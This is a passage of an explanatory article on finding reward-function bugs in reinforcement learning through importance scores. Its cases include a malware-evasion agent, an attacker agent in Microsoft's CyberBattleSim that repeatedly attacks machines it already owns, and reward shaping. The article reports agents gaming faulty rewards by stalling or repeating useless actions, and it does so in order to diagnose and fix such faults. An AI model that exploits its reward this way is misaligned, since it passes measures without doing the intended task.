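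A programmer could also reward the agent only when the detection score falls below its lowest point so far in the episode. This reward is non-Markovian because it depends on the episode's history, but the agent receives it only once for each bit of progress.

The importance scores point to the repeated reward. They show that the later actions earned a reward without affecting the outcome, as we would expect if the agent were being rewarded again for earlier progress. They don't show whether the reward depends on information missing from the state. A developer who concluded only that the reward should be Markovian might add sc₀ to the state, which would satisfy the definition but leave the more harmful fault, the repeated reward, in place.

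The near-zero rewards are another separate problem. Small rewards alone would not cause equal rewards to receive very different importance scores. Cheng and colleagues presumably found this problem by inspecting the reward values after the scores and the disappointing training results gave them reason to.

### The repair

Cheng and colleagues made two changes. They rewrote the reward so that it depended only on the current and next states, and they multiplied the rewards before success by 3. They describe the new rule in words and give no formula, but the natural reading is

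3 × (sc_{t−1} − sc_t).

Before scaling, the rewards under this rule telescope, which means that the intermediate terms cancel when we add them up:

(sc₀ − sc₁) + (sc₁ − sc₂) + … + (sc_{T−1} − sc_T) = sc₀ − sc_T.

Without discounting, an agent that fails to evade the detector therefore earns three times the overall drop in detection score, whatever actions it took. If an action raises the score, the agent loses exactly what it will earn by lowering it again, so it gains nothing by alternating between the two. A wasted step now earns nothing and delays the reward of 10, which lowers the agent's return under any discounting. Such rewards are closely related to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

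The two changes have opposite effects on near-zero rewards, one of the problems they were supposed to solve. Multiplying by 3 makes the nonzero rewards easier to notice, but rewarding only the change at each step produces more zeros, which scaling can't change. In the invented example, the original rule gives ten rewards of 0.25, while the new rule gives one reward of 0.75 and nine zeros. If near-zero rewards had been the main obstacle, one might have expected the new rule to make things worse.

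To test the repair, Cheng and colleagues trained a new agent for 100 epochs, or rounds of training, with the same settings as before. They then tested it in three trials of 500 runs. The evasion rate was 72.0%, compared with 42.2% under the original reward.

The two agents can be compared fairly by evasion rate because it doesn't depend on how the reward function scores partial progress. Their returns would not have been comparable, because the same behavior can earn a different return under each rule. For example, an agent that lowered the score by 0.25 and then wasted nine steps would have a return of 2.5 under the old rule and 0.75 under the new one.

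### How much of the improvement came from fixing the bug?

Sampling error can't explain an improvement of almost 30 percentage points, because with 1,500 test runs, chance would typically move the measured rate by only about one point. Variation in training is a more serious concern. Two agents trained the same way can turn out differently, and Cheng and colleagues describe training only one agent with the new reward.

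The paper's appendix gives some idea of how much agents vary. The agent in the separate experiment had also trained for 100 epochs with the original reward, but it evaded the detector in 33.8% of runs, not 42.2%. Chance would typically account for about two points of that gap in a test of 500 runs. This agent almost always chose one action, and its counts don't include the action that prompted the investigation, so the puzzling run almost certainly came from another agent. The original reward seems to have produced agents that got stuck in different ways.

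Even so, the improvement was probably not just luck, though its size is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 6.9 points for the 42.2% result. If that reflects differences between trained agents, the new agent was more than four standard deviations better. It was 38 points better than the 33.8% agent.

It is harder to say which of the two changes caused the gain. The obvious test is to train several agents on each of four reward functions: the original and rewritten rules, each with and without the factor of 3. Cheng and colleagues report results for only two of these, the original rule without the factor and the rewritten rule with it. The factor of 3 might account for much of the gain or none of it, or it might help only in combination with the rewritten rule.

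*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that multiplying rewards by a constant more than doubled PPO's average reward in three simulated walking and hopping tasks. The suggested explanation is that PPO compares rewards with a value function's estimates, which start out at a certain size, and if the two differ greatly in size, the larger dominates the comparison. This scaling doesn't change what the agent should do, because multiplying every reward by the same amount leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

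Cheng and colleagues scaled only the rewards before success and left the reward for success at 10. This might have helped the agent learn faster from its early progress, but it also made a dead end slightly more attractive, which could change the best policy. In the invented choice between the dependable dead end and the long shot, tripling the rewards for progress raises the chance of success that the long shot needs from 2.5% to 7.5%.

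The rewritten rule may also have helped for reasons that have little to do with the bug. After the first drop in the example, the original rule adds a constant 0.25 to every reward until the agent succeeds. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that adding a constant can disrupt training even when it doesn't change the best policy. In that study, shifting all the rewards up or down by the same amount initially had a large effect on how well trained agents defended a simulated network. A standard implementation of PPO limits the combined size of its updates to the policy and the value function, so large errors in one can shrink the update to the other. After the researchers separated the two updates and tuned the training settings further, they concluded that the sign of the reward was not the main factor.

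In the malware environment, a constant extra reward also changes the best policy, because an agent stops receiving it once it succeeds. Removing this reward takes away an incentive to stall and changes the reward values PPO learns from. If an agent did better after the repair, either effect could have been the reason.

### What better exploration achieved under the old reward

RICE's results are the strongest reason to doubt that the original reward was a severe obstacle. Cheng and colleagues used RICE to refine agents without changing the reward for evading the detector or for partial progress. It raised the evasion rate from 42.2% to 57.5% in their main experiment and from 33.8% to 68.2% in the separate experiment. The latter rate was less than four percentage points below what the repaired reward achieved.

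In the separate experiment, another 30 epochs of PPO brought the agent to only 38.8%. Training from a mixture of the usual starting points and the high-scoring steps brought it to 58.4%, and adding the bonus for unfamiliar states brought it to 68.2%. The agent also shifted towards actions it had rarely or never used before, so its main problem may have been that it settled on one action too early.

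This is consistent with a reward that hinders learning without making success a bad choice. The original rule rewards an agent for staying where it is, so an agent has less reason to keep exploring once it finds a modest improvement. An exploration bonus offsets that incentive, while a better reward removes it. Both methods would then address the same problem, which would explain their similar evasion rates. But the results could also have a simpler explanation, that the original reward did little damage and almost anything that led the agent to try more actions would have helped.

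Cheng and colleagues could have learned more by applying RICE to the agent with the repaired reward. A result still near 72% would suggest that the repair and the extra exploration solve the same problem. A large improvement would mean that the agent was still missing good solutions after the repair.

A comparison with random actions would have helped too. In Filar's project, an agent that chose its actions at random evaded the same kind of detector in 88.5% of runs. The two results aren't comparable, because Filar gives 50 steps as an example of a run's maximum length, whereas Cheng and colleagues allowed ten. The random agent's runs lasted 16.3 steps on average. If its failed runs took the full 50 steps, its successful ones averaged about 12, and a limit of ten would have cut some of them short. Still, its success suggests that varying the actions helps in this environment, and the trained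 agents varied theirs very little.

RICE's assumption that random actions never help on average may fail for an agent that keeps repeating a useless action. Cheng and colleagues took the low scores to mean that the repeats were redundant, but they could also mean that the repeats were mistakes, like the blunders in Breakthrough. Either reading is a reason to check the reward, since neither a redundant action nor a mistake should earn as much as a useful one.

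### Could they have found it without the scores?

The reward rule fits on one line, and a careful reader may notice that sc₀ − sc_t never subtracts the progress already made. A log that printed the detection score beside the reward at each step would make the problem easier to see. For the invented episode, it would show the score staying at 0.70 while the agent kept receiving a reward of 0.25. Printing the extra column takes almost no time, while training the mask network for this environment took 41,340 seconds, or about eleven and a half hours.

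On the other hand, people often overlook simple mistakes until something gives them a reason to check. The reward was in public code, and Cheng and colleagues had trained agents with it before they found the fault. They credit their explanation results with the discovery, and there is no reason to doubt that these results prompted them to look. To find the fault with the log, they would also have had to know to print the detection score. The mask network's importance scores contrasted with the rewards without anyone first deciding which part of the environment to suspect.

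There was no control group of developers who had the code and the training results but no importance scores. Rachum and colleagues plan to include such a group in their benchmark. Cheng and colleagues also knew the method well because they invented it, and another developer might not have pursued the contrast between two columns of numbers.

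## How did they expose two faults in Microsoft's network-attack simulator?

A year before the malware case, Yu and colleagues found two faults in a reward function in Microsoft's *CyberBattleSim* by following up a single importance score that made no sense to them. *CyberBattleSim* is an open-source simulator of attacks on company networks, in which an attacking agent starts in control of one machine and tries to take over the others.

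Yu and colleagues used two network layouts, a chain and a random one. In the chain, each machine gives access only to the next. The agent earns a reward of 100 for each new machine it takes over and 5,000 for taking over the whole network. In the random layout, connections and weaknesses vary from machine to machine, and the agent earns between 10 and 100 for each new machine. Episodes last about 100 steps.

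### An important step in an odd place

In one run on the random layout, AIRS gave its highest scores to the last two steps. This made sense to Yu and colleagues because the agent gets a large bonus for completing its takeover of the network. In another run, which failed, AIRS marked a step in the middle as the most important, which they found counterintuitive.

An AIRS score reflects prediction rather than cause, so Yu and colleagues checked it by replaying the run up to that step, replacing the agent's action with a random one and letting the policy choose the remaining actions. This time the agent took over the entire network.

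They then looked more closely at the original run. The agent had kept attacking machines it already controlled instead of looking for new ones. Yu and colleagues call the state that AIRS had picked out a "trap", and they traced the behaviour to two faults in the reward function:

- It never subtracted a cost for time.
- It rewarded attacks between two machines that the agent already owned.

One successful replay is weak evidence that AIRS had found the decisive step. If an agent is stuck in a loop, a random action at any of several steps might free it. In the accuracy tests on the random layout, a random action changed the reward by an average of 1,539 at the step AIRS chose and 1,444 at a randomly chosen step. Changes that large must come mostly from winning or losing the bonus, so a single random action often decided the outcome of a run, whichever step it replaced. AIRS had a clearer advantage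 on the chain.

Yu and colleagues could have checked whether AIRS picked the right step by replacing every action in the failed run, one at a time. Their timings imply that this would have taken about 15 seconds on the chain and 27 seconds on the random layout. But the two faults are real even if AIRS picked the wrong step, since anyone examining the run could see the repetition and confirm its cause in the reward code.

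The clue here was a mismatch between the importance scores and what Yu and colleagues expected from their knowledge of the task. They also needed that knowledge to see that attacking a captured machine was pointless. Still, this agent's problem was similar to the malware agent's, since both could earn rewards by repeating actions that got them no further.

### Why the agent kept attacking its own machines

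Both faults encourage the agent to repeat actions. Without a time penalty, a failed attack earns 0, so the agent loses nothing by trying it again. The agent also earns rewards for some useless attacks between captured machines. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes the simulator's reward as depending on the type of action, its result and the value of the machine. A rule like this could easily reward a successful attack even if the agent gained nothing by it.

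Neither fault necessarily makes stalling the best policy. As in the malware environment, wasting a step before success increases the agent's total discounted reward only if the step earns more than discounting takes off the final reward. With γ = 0.99 and 5,000 for completing the takeover, a useless attack would have to earn more than 50. Yu and colleagues don't say how much such attacks earned. But agents trained with the original reward succeeded in more than 80% of runs, so the faults usually didn't stop them from finishing. Perhaps the agent got stuck mainly in states where it hadn't learned how to make further progress, so it repeated itself for a small reward.

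A short-sighted agent would fall into the trap much more easily. The example run in Microsoft's project description trains the same general kind of agent with a discount factor of 0.015. At that value, a bonus of 5,000 three steps away is worth less than 0.02. If the agent needs one preparatory step before it can take a machine worth 100, that step is worth 1.5, so the agent would prefer a useless attack with a larger immediate reward. If Yu and colleagues kept this setting, the discount factor is partly to blame.

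### Testing the two patches

Yu and colleagues wrote a patch for each fault. Patch 1 adds a time penalty to every action, and patch 2 removes the reward for attacks on machines the agent already owns. The team trained an agent with the same settings under each version of the reward function and measured its average success rate over 500 runs.

| Reward function | Chain | Random layout |
|---|---|---|
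| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Patch 1 (time cost) | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Patch 2 (no reward for attacking owned machines) | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both patches | 99.7% | 92.5% |

On the chain, either patch removes nearly all the failures, which leaves almost nothing for the other to improve. On the random layout, patch 1 accounts for nearly all of the gain. The success rate there is 2 points lower with patch 2 alone than with no patch, and 0.4 points higher with both patches than with patch 1 alone. With 500 runs, chance could easily produce differences of that size, so the table doesn't show that patch 2 has any effect on the random layout.

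The gains of 10 to 12 points from patch 1 are too large to be sampling error. Luck in training could have contributed, because Yu and colleagues describe training only one agent for each reward function and layout. This is less of a concern because the gain appears on both layouts, and again on the random layout when patch 2 is also in place.

Yu and colleagues tested the patches separately, which gave them information that Cheng and colleagues lacked about their own malware repair. Testing only the combination might have led Yu and colleagues to credit both patches with an improvement that patch 1 achieves by itself. If they had tested only patch 2 on the random layout, they might have abandoned it, even though the simulator would still have wrongly rewarded attacks on captured machines, which have nothing to do with taking over more of the network.

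If the two-point drop is real, Yu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for it. Patch 2 rewards fewer of the agent's actions. The chain has only two types of weakness, so an agent can soon find working attacks by chance. The random layout has more types, so the agent has to search longer with little to guide it. The faulty rewards may have helped that search if they taught the agent which kinds of attack tended to succeed.

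It is less obvious why a time penalty should help so much. A penalty that is the same for every action can only favour actions that end the episode sooner. At 1 per step, finishing 50 steps early would avoid a penalty of only 50, which is small next to a bonus of 5,000.

The time penalty may matter more for how the agent learns. Yu and colleagues trained agents that estimate the value of each action, and such estimates typically start near zero. Without a time penalty, the estimate for a useless action stays near zero, so the agent doesn't rank it below actions it hasn't tried. With the penalty, the estimate falls below zero and the agent has a reason to try something else. This would also explain why patch 2 does no harm once patch 1 is in place.

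### Bugs or enhancements?

Yu and colleagues sent Microsoft two bug reports. Microsoft acknowledged the findings and labelled them as enhancements to the simulator. Software projects usually use that label for suggested improvements rather than defects, so Microsoft's response doesn't settle whether the original reward was a mistake, though Yu and colleagues suspect it was an oversight.

The documentation gives them some support. Microsoft compares agents by how many steps they take to reach their goal as well as by their total reward, so time evidently mattered to the designers. The designers could also have followed an earlier model that has neither fault. In the simulator that Schwartz and Kurniawati describe in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the reward is the value of any newly captured machine minus the cost of the action.

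A designer might still leave out a time cost for simplicity. Rewarding attacks on a captured machine is harder to defend, unless they reveal something new. If some of these attacks did, patch 2 may have removed useful rewards along with the useless ones, which would be another reason it hurt when used alone.

The public record doesn't show whether Microsoft adopted either patch. Yu and colleagues left the report numbers out of their paper to keep the submission anonymous. As of March 2025, Microsoft's project description mentioned neither the faults nor a change to the reward. Yu and colleagues' code page links to the simulator but doesn't describe the patches. Their paper doesn't give the size of the time penalty, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one.

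### Judging rewards by what happens to the network

Yu and colleagues judged their patches by success rate, which, like the evasion rate in the malware case, doesn't depend on the reward function. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, applied the same principle to agents that defend networks. They tested the kinds of design choice that Yu and colleagues had to make, namely whether to penalize actions and how often to give rewards, but they didn't use importance scores.

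Researchers in this field usually judge a defender by its return, which works only if the reward function measures the right thing. For example, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) write in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* that an agent with consistently higher reward has learned a more effective policy.

Bates and colleagues instead scored each step by the number of machines under the attacker's control, so lower scores are better. They included machines that the attacker captured and the defender restored within the same step, which the usual rewards don't count. If the attacker held three machines during a step but only two at the end, the score was three.

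They compared five reward functions in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 machines. For each reward function, network size and order of moves, they trained 25 agents. These are the average scores of the agents trained with PPO when they could also place decoys:

| Reward at each step | Machines compromised |
|---|---|
| +1 if none are compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if none are compromised | 2.69 |
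| −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 |

The rewards for a clean network did best. On the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained with each of the top two reward functions learned the best possible defence, while no agent trained with the other three did.

A penalty of 1 per compromised machine is almost the same as the score, except for captures that the defender reverses within a step. An agent that minimised this penalty perfectly should therefore do well. The agent trained with it did poorly, which suggests that a reward function can describe the goal accurately and still be hard to learn from.

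The reward function at the bottom of the table has a different problem. It gives the agent no information until every machine in the network is compromised, and a defender that improves slightly may never lose the whole network again. When the attacker moved first, these agents had an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, even though the attacker compromised an average of 9.3 machines in networks that averaged about 17.

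These results fit the explanation that Yu and colleagues gave for patch 2. Sparse rewards worked well only when agents encountered them often. Bates and colleagues point out that their defenders begin each episode with a clean network or close to it, so they can immediately receive a reward for keeping it clean. An attacker in CyberBattleSim begins far from its goal and would probably learn much more slowly if it were rewarded only for taking over the whole network.

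A penalty for actions can also do harm if it is out of proportion to the other penalties. In CAGE 2, a more detailed training environment, the default reward function subtracts 1 whenever the defender restores a machine, but only 0.1 for each step that the attacker controls an ordinary user's machine. Under those two penalties alone, restoring a user's machine is worthwhile only if it keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps. But the attacker has to pass through user machines to reach the more valuable enterprise machines and the operational server, its final target.

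Bates and colleagues found that agents trained with the default reward restored user machines about 16 times per 100-step episode and enterprise machines 57 times. Agents rewarded only for confining the attacker and keeping the network clean restored user machines 63 times and enterprise machines 3 times. They also made fewer restorations in total, 66 compared with 86, although their reward function didn't penalize restorations.

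Their overall score was only slightly better, at 1.29 compromised machines compared with 1.41, and the confidence intervals overlap. They did worse at protecting the operational server, which the attacker disrupted 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the default reward. The score counts every machine equally, so a company that cared mainly about that server would have good reason to prefer the default.

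## When does a surprising score mean that the reward is wrong?

A surprising score is good evidence of a reward bug only if it would have been unlikely under a correct reward function. Correct reward functions can also produce surprising scores, and neither AIRS nor RICE reports how often this happens. Conversely, a badly wrong reward function may produce no surprising scores.

### Wrong rewards that agree with their scores

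Importance scores can't show what the designer meant, because they are computed from the reward function as written. For example, two teams might run the same gridworld code, in which the agent earns 20 for entering a pit. The first team uses the pits as loading bays and wants the agent to enter them, but the second team meant to type −20. If both teams train the same agent, they will get the same scores, so the second team can't discover its mistake from the scores alone.

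Comparing the scores with the rewards won't help if the reward function is wrong in a consistent way. Suppose the cleaning robot that Dharna and colleagues describe gets one attempt at each object as it drives past, and earns 1 if the object disappears from view. It pushes a mug under the sofa and earns 1. A random action would probably have left the mug in view, so the step also has a score of about 1. The reward and the score match, as they will for every other object the robot hides. A more accurate explanation method would only make them match more closely.

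A person can still catch the fault by looking at what the robot did at the high-scoring steps. The scores narrow a long run down to a few moments, but somebody has to recognise that a mug doesn't belong under the sofa. A measure that doesn't use the reward function, such as the number of objects in their proper places, can also reveal the fault. If the return rises during training while that number stays low, the reward function is probably wrong, even if its rewards match the scores closely.

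### Changing the rewards without changing the scores

A mismatch between rewards and scores doesn't prove that anything is wrong either. The clearest demonstration comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns an extra

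F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They also proved that no other form of extra reward comes with this guarantee, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works.

To see why the guarantee holds, we can add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

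The potentials in between cancel, as the detection scores did in the repaired malware reward. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends only on the starting state, so every return from a given start shifts by the same amount.

Most importance scores are differences between returns, so this shift cancels out. The brute-force method compares two episodes with the same start. StateMask compares the agent's expected return with the masked agent's, and both shift equally. RICE maximises a masked return, and adding a constant doesn't change where the maximum is. The gap between the best action's value and the average is also unchanged, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for the best policy. Value-max is an exception because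 it uses the value of the state itself, which changes by a different amount in each state.

Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C to an exit worth 10, without discounting. It has two actions in each room. In A, both lead to B. In B, the wrong action drops the agent through a trapdoor, which ends the episode with no reward. In C, the wrong action leads to a side exit worth 6. The designer adds shaping with potentials Φ(A) = 4, Φ(B) = 9 and Φ(C) = 2, and a potential of zero wherever the episode ends.

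| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A to B | 0 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2: B to C | 0 | 2 − 9 = −7 | −7 | 10 |
| 3: C to exit | 10 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 8 | 4 |
| Return | 10 | −4 | 6 | |

We can check step 2. The penalty for falling through the trapdoor is now 9, so the return for that episode is 5 − 9 = −4. This is 10 less than the new return of 6, just as 0 was 10 less than the original return of 10.

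The same policy is still the best one under the new rewards, even though they seem to conflict badly with the importance scores. The agent earns 5 at a step where its choice makes no difference, and loses 7 for getting the most important step right.

In fact, a designer can produce any column of rewards this way, as long as the path doesn't visit a state twice. If r is the original reward at a step and r′ is the one the designer wants, the potentials follow by working backwards from the end:

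Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) + r − r′.

Potentials of −4, −4 and 6 for the three rooms would change the rewards to 0, 10 and 4, which match the scores exactly. The same method would also work on a faulty reward function, so neither a perfect match nor a mismatch shows whether there is a bug.

These results are for a fixed policy. If the developer retrains the agent with the new rewards, it may learn a different policy, and then its scores will differ too.

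### Episodes that run out of time

The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an intuitive reason. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next step. If the episode ends on arrival, shaping never subtracts the potential, so it stays in the return.

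This often happens when a time limit stops an episode in an ordinary state. The amount left over is γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on the agent's state when the episode stops. As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, maximising the shaped return is then no longer the same as maximising the original return.

Suppose the agent in the three-room example can also wait, and time runs out after two steps. Without shaping, walking on to C and waiting in B both return 0. With shaping, walking on returns 5 − 7 = −2, while waiting returns 5 + 0 = 5. The agent now gets 7 more by waiting in B than by walking on, so the scores change too.

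Discounting shrinks the problem in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 324 steps leaves about 4% of the last state's potential in the return, compared with 61% for 50 steps and 90% for 10. When episodes have a short time limit, a developer should therefore check how the code handles the last step before treating a mismatch as harmless shaping.

The usual fix is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. But if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, every failed episode from the same start then gets the same return, no matter how close the agent came. Designers may therefore leave the final potential in place on purpose, even though this may change the best policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) uses a form of shaping that does this.

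### Rewards for dying and for standing still

Shaping can produce rewards that look like obvious mistakes. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal as the distance to the goal shrank. It was also 0 in the lava, because falling in ended the episode.

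Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore raised the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earned about 0.5. With a potential based on straight-line distance, the best step towards the goal earned only about 0.12. Dying is still never the best choice, because the extra rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only reaching the goal earns the task reward. But someone reading the log might well suspect a missing minus sign.

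The agent also earned a small reward for staying in place, equal to γΦ(s) − Φ(s), or 0.01 per step at the start of this grid. Without discounting, an agent that stood still for all 324 steps would collect 3.24, while one that reached the goal in 20 steps would collect only about 2.0, including the task reward. A developer who plotted undiscounted rewards would therefore see standing still score higher than reaching the goal. With discounting, reaching the goal correctly scores higher, at about 1.8 compared with about 1.0 for standing still.

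Shaping can still do harm when it leaves the best policy unchanged, because PPO learns from individual rewards and short runs of them as well as from the return of a whole episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that the straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. A potential based on the shortest open path helped agents learn faster on the lava grid, but on a similar grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. Penalizing agents for standing still didn't prevent this, so the small reward for doing nothing can't be the whole explanation.

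A developer therefore needs to know whether a suspicious reward makes the wrong behaviour best, and whether it makes the right behaviour harder to learn. The shaping theorem addresses only the first question. An unintended reward for dying that slowed learning would still be a bug, even if it left the best behaviour unchanged.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that does make the wrong behaviour attractive. It rewarded any increase in potential and ignored any decrease, so an agent could earn 0.118 every six actions, including turns, by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares. Doing this forever has a discounted value of about 2.0, whereas reaching the goal earned less than 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that, like this one, can't be written as a change in potential.

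A developer can tell this fault from harmless shaping by adding up the extra rewards around a loop that brings the agent back to the same state. The total grows with every lap if the bonus is faulty, whereas the rewards from potential-based shaping nearly cancel. The developer has to check the whole loop because a single step can earn a positive reward in both cases.

### Innocent causes in the task and the agent

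Even without shaping, the reward for an action often comes later. An agent might pick up a key at step 2 and use it to open a treasure chest at step 9. Picking up the key earns no reward itself, but the agent needs the key to get the treasure.

Conversely, a step can bring a large reward and get a low importance score even when the reward function is correct. Cheng and colleagues examined a game of StarCraft II in which the agent's only reward was 1 for winning, received at the end of the game. StateMask rated the early steps, in which the agent gathered resources and prepared its army, as important. It rated the last few steps as unimportant, because the opponent's army had already collapsed and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without further orders.

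Steps that matter can also get low scores. For example, the two switch presses both score zero because either one opens the door. A developer who concluded that the presses were useless might remove a sensible reward for them. Replacing both presses at once would show that they matter.

Good and bad steps may cancel out, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of StateMask. Suppose a skilful move at step 3 gains the agent 5 compared with acting at random, and a blunder at step 7 loses it 5. If the mask network randomises both, the return stays the same, so it can rate both as unimportant. Replacing one action at a time would give scores of 5 and −5. But averaging over the alternative actions can still hide effects within a single step. If one alternative would gain the agent 3 and another would lose it 3, the average loss is zero, although the choice matters.

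High scores can be misleading when a random action takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose two equally short corridors lead to a treasure worth 10, and the agent has only used the left one. A random action sends it into the right one, where it bumps into walls until time runs out. The step gets a high score because the agent loses 10, but a better-trained agent would have lost nothing.

Agents do tend to learn least about the states they seldom visit. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool in which an agent learns to cross a five-by-five grid, which is small enough to calculate the correct value of every state. After 50,000 training episodes, the agent chose correctly in 98.5% of states on average, and its remaining mistakes were in rarely visited states far from the start.

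If an agent has learned almost nothing, all its scores may be uninformative. Cheng and colleagues found this problem in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. After a million training steps, their agent still often got stuck where it started, and RICE then worked no better than its exploration bonus alone. They think the explanations were meaningless because the agent had visited only a narrow range of states.

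If the car fails no matter which action the program replaces, every step gets a similarly low score, including the steps that build up speed. A developer who expected those steps to matter would find a mismatch even if the reward function was correct. The agent could be this weak because rewards are too rare or too small, or because of a poor learning algorithm or too little training.

### When two mask networks disagree

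The choice of explanation method can also create or remove a mismatch. For example, StateMask and RICE can give opposite scores to a step at which the agent makes a mistake. We can derive this from the two methods' objectives, although Cheng and colleagues don't state it as a general result.

Suppose the agent visits a state once per episode, and acting at random there would raise its expected return by g. The mask network randomises the action in this state with probability m and leaves every other action alone. Ignoring discounting, the masked agent's expected return is η + mg, where η is the original agent's expected return.

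StateMask minimises the difference between the two returns, which is mg. The difference is smallest when m = 0, so the network keeps the agent's action and marks the step as important. RICE maximises the masked return plus a bonus of α for masking:

η + mg + mα.

This is largest when m = 1, so the network randomises the action and marks the step as unimportant. For example, if the agent receives a penalty of 5 for walking into a pit and a random action would bring an average penalty of 1, then g = 4. StateMask treats this as a change of 4 to avoid, while RICE treats it as a gain of 4.

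When a step is helpful, g is negative, and both methods keep the agent's action if randomising it would lose more reward than the masking bonus adds. They disagree when g is positive, which RICE assumes never happens.

For StateMask, this is only a tendency, because its network may still mask a mistake if a good step elsewhere offsets it or if the bonus for masking outweighs the change in return.

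The experiments on weak agents fit this account. In one losing game of Connect 4, StateMask gave its highest score to the agent's second-last move, which threw away a chance to win. In Pong, it picked out the moment the agent moved its paddle too far up and missed the ball. The earlier test of return-maximising masks also supports this account, though Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the two methods' scores for each mistake, which would have been more direct evidence.

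If RICE gives a low score to a step that earns a reward, the action may be redundant or harmful. To find out which, the developer can replay the episode several times with random actions at that step. If the return stays the same, the action was redundant. If it rises, the agent missed a larger reward later by taking this one, which suggests that it has learned badly rather than that the reward function is wrong.

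### Poor learning or a wrong reward?

In Jueng's grid, two different changes to the reward led to the same outcome. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the corner opposite its starting point, which takes eight moves. Two pits are only four moves from the start, and falling into one ends the episode and normally gives −10. Any other move gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit to 5 and then to 20. In both cases, all ten trained agents ended up in a pit.

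| Reward for the pit | Return from going to the pit | Return from going to the goal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | Go to the goal |
| 20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | Go to the pit |

The best policy is to go to the pit instead of the goal once the pit is worth more than about 7.8. The agents that got a reward of 20 for the pit had found the best policy for a bad reward function, but those that got 5 had failed to find the best policy. They reached the pit early in training, and because the episode ended there, they rarely got far enough to discover the goal. Jueng admits to first mistaking the case with a reward of 5 for an agent exploiting its reward function.

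Importance scores probably wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the agent is beside the pit, a random action moves it one square back, and it then returns. The agent loses about 0.7 from this detour if the pit is worth 5, and about 2.1 if the pit is worth 20. In both cases, the last step's score is between 10% and 14% of its reward, so the two columns show almost the same pattern.

Jueng told the cases apart by calculating the best policy exactly. This is rarely possible for larger tasks, but a developer can often script the intended behaviour, or demonstrate it by hand, and calculate its return under the reward function. If the intended behaviour has a higher return than the agent's, the agent has learned badly. If it has a lower return, the reward function rewards the wrong behaviour more. This test needs no importance scores, though they may help the developer decide what to test.

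But finding that an agent has learned badly doesn't rule out a mistake in the reward function. Jueng calls the case with a reward of 5 an exploration failure, which fairly describes how it happened. However, the agents learned the right route when the penalty for the pit was 10, and Jueng made them fail by changing that number. If a designer had typed 5 instead of −5, most people would call it a reward bug. More exploration might get the agent to the goal, but so might correcting the typo. As with the reward for stepping into lava, a reward function can contain a mistake worth fixing even when its best policy is the right one.

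### Which faults would each mismatch reveal?

The table below applies these arguments to some common faults. Researchers have reported finding three of them through importance scores: repeated reward for old progress in the malware environment, and a missing time penalty and rewards for useless attacks in the network simulator. The other entries are inferences that assume the scores are accurate.

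Two of the rows concern bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus may change which run is best.

Comparing the scores with expectations can reveal more of these faults than comparing them with the rewards. It also avoids false alarms from potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards but usually not the scores.

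| Fault | Do the rewards and scores clash? | Do the scores clash with expectations? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent earns a reward again and again for old progress | Yes. Later steps earn rewards but score low | Probably not. Useless repeats should score low |
| A useless action earns a reward | Often not. Replacing the action loses its reward | Yes, if the useless action scores high |
| Wasting time costs nothing | No. Wasted steps earn nothing and score about zero | Sometimes, if the developer expected delays to matter |
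| The agent can leave an object and return to collect it again | Not reliably | Yes. Later visits may matter as much as the first |
| Every step earns a bonus until the episode ends | Yes. Many steps earn it whatever the agent does | Yes, if actions that put off the ending score high |
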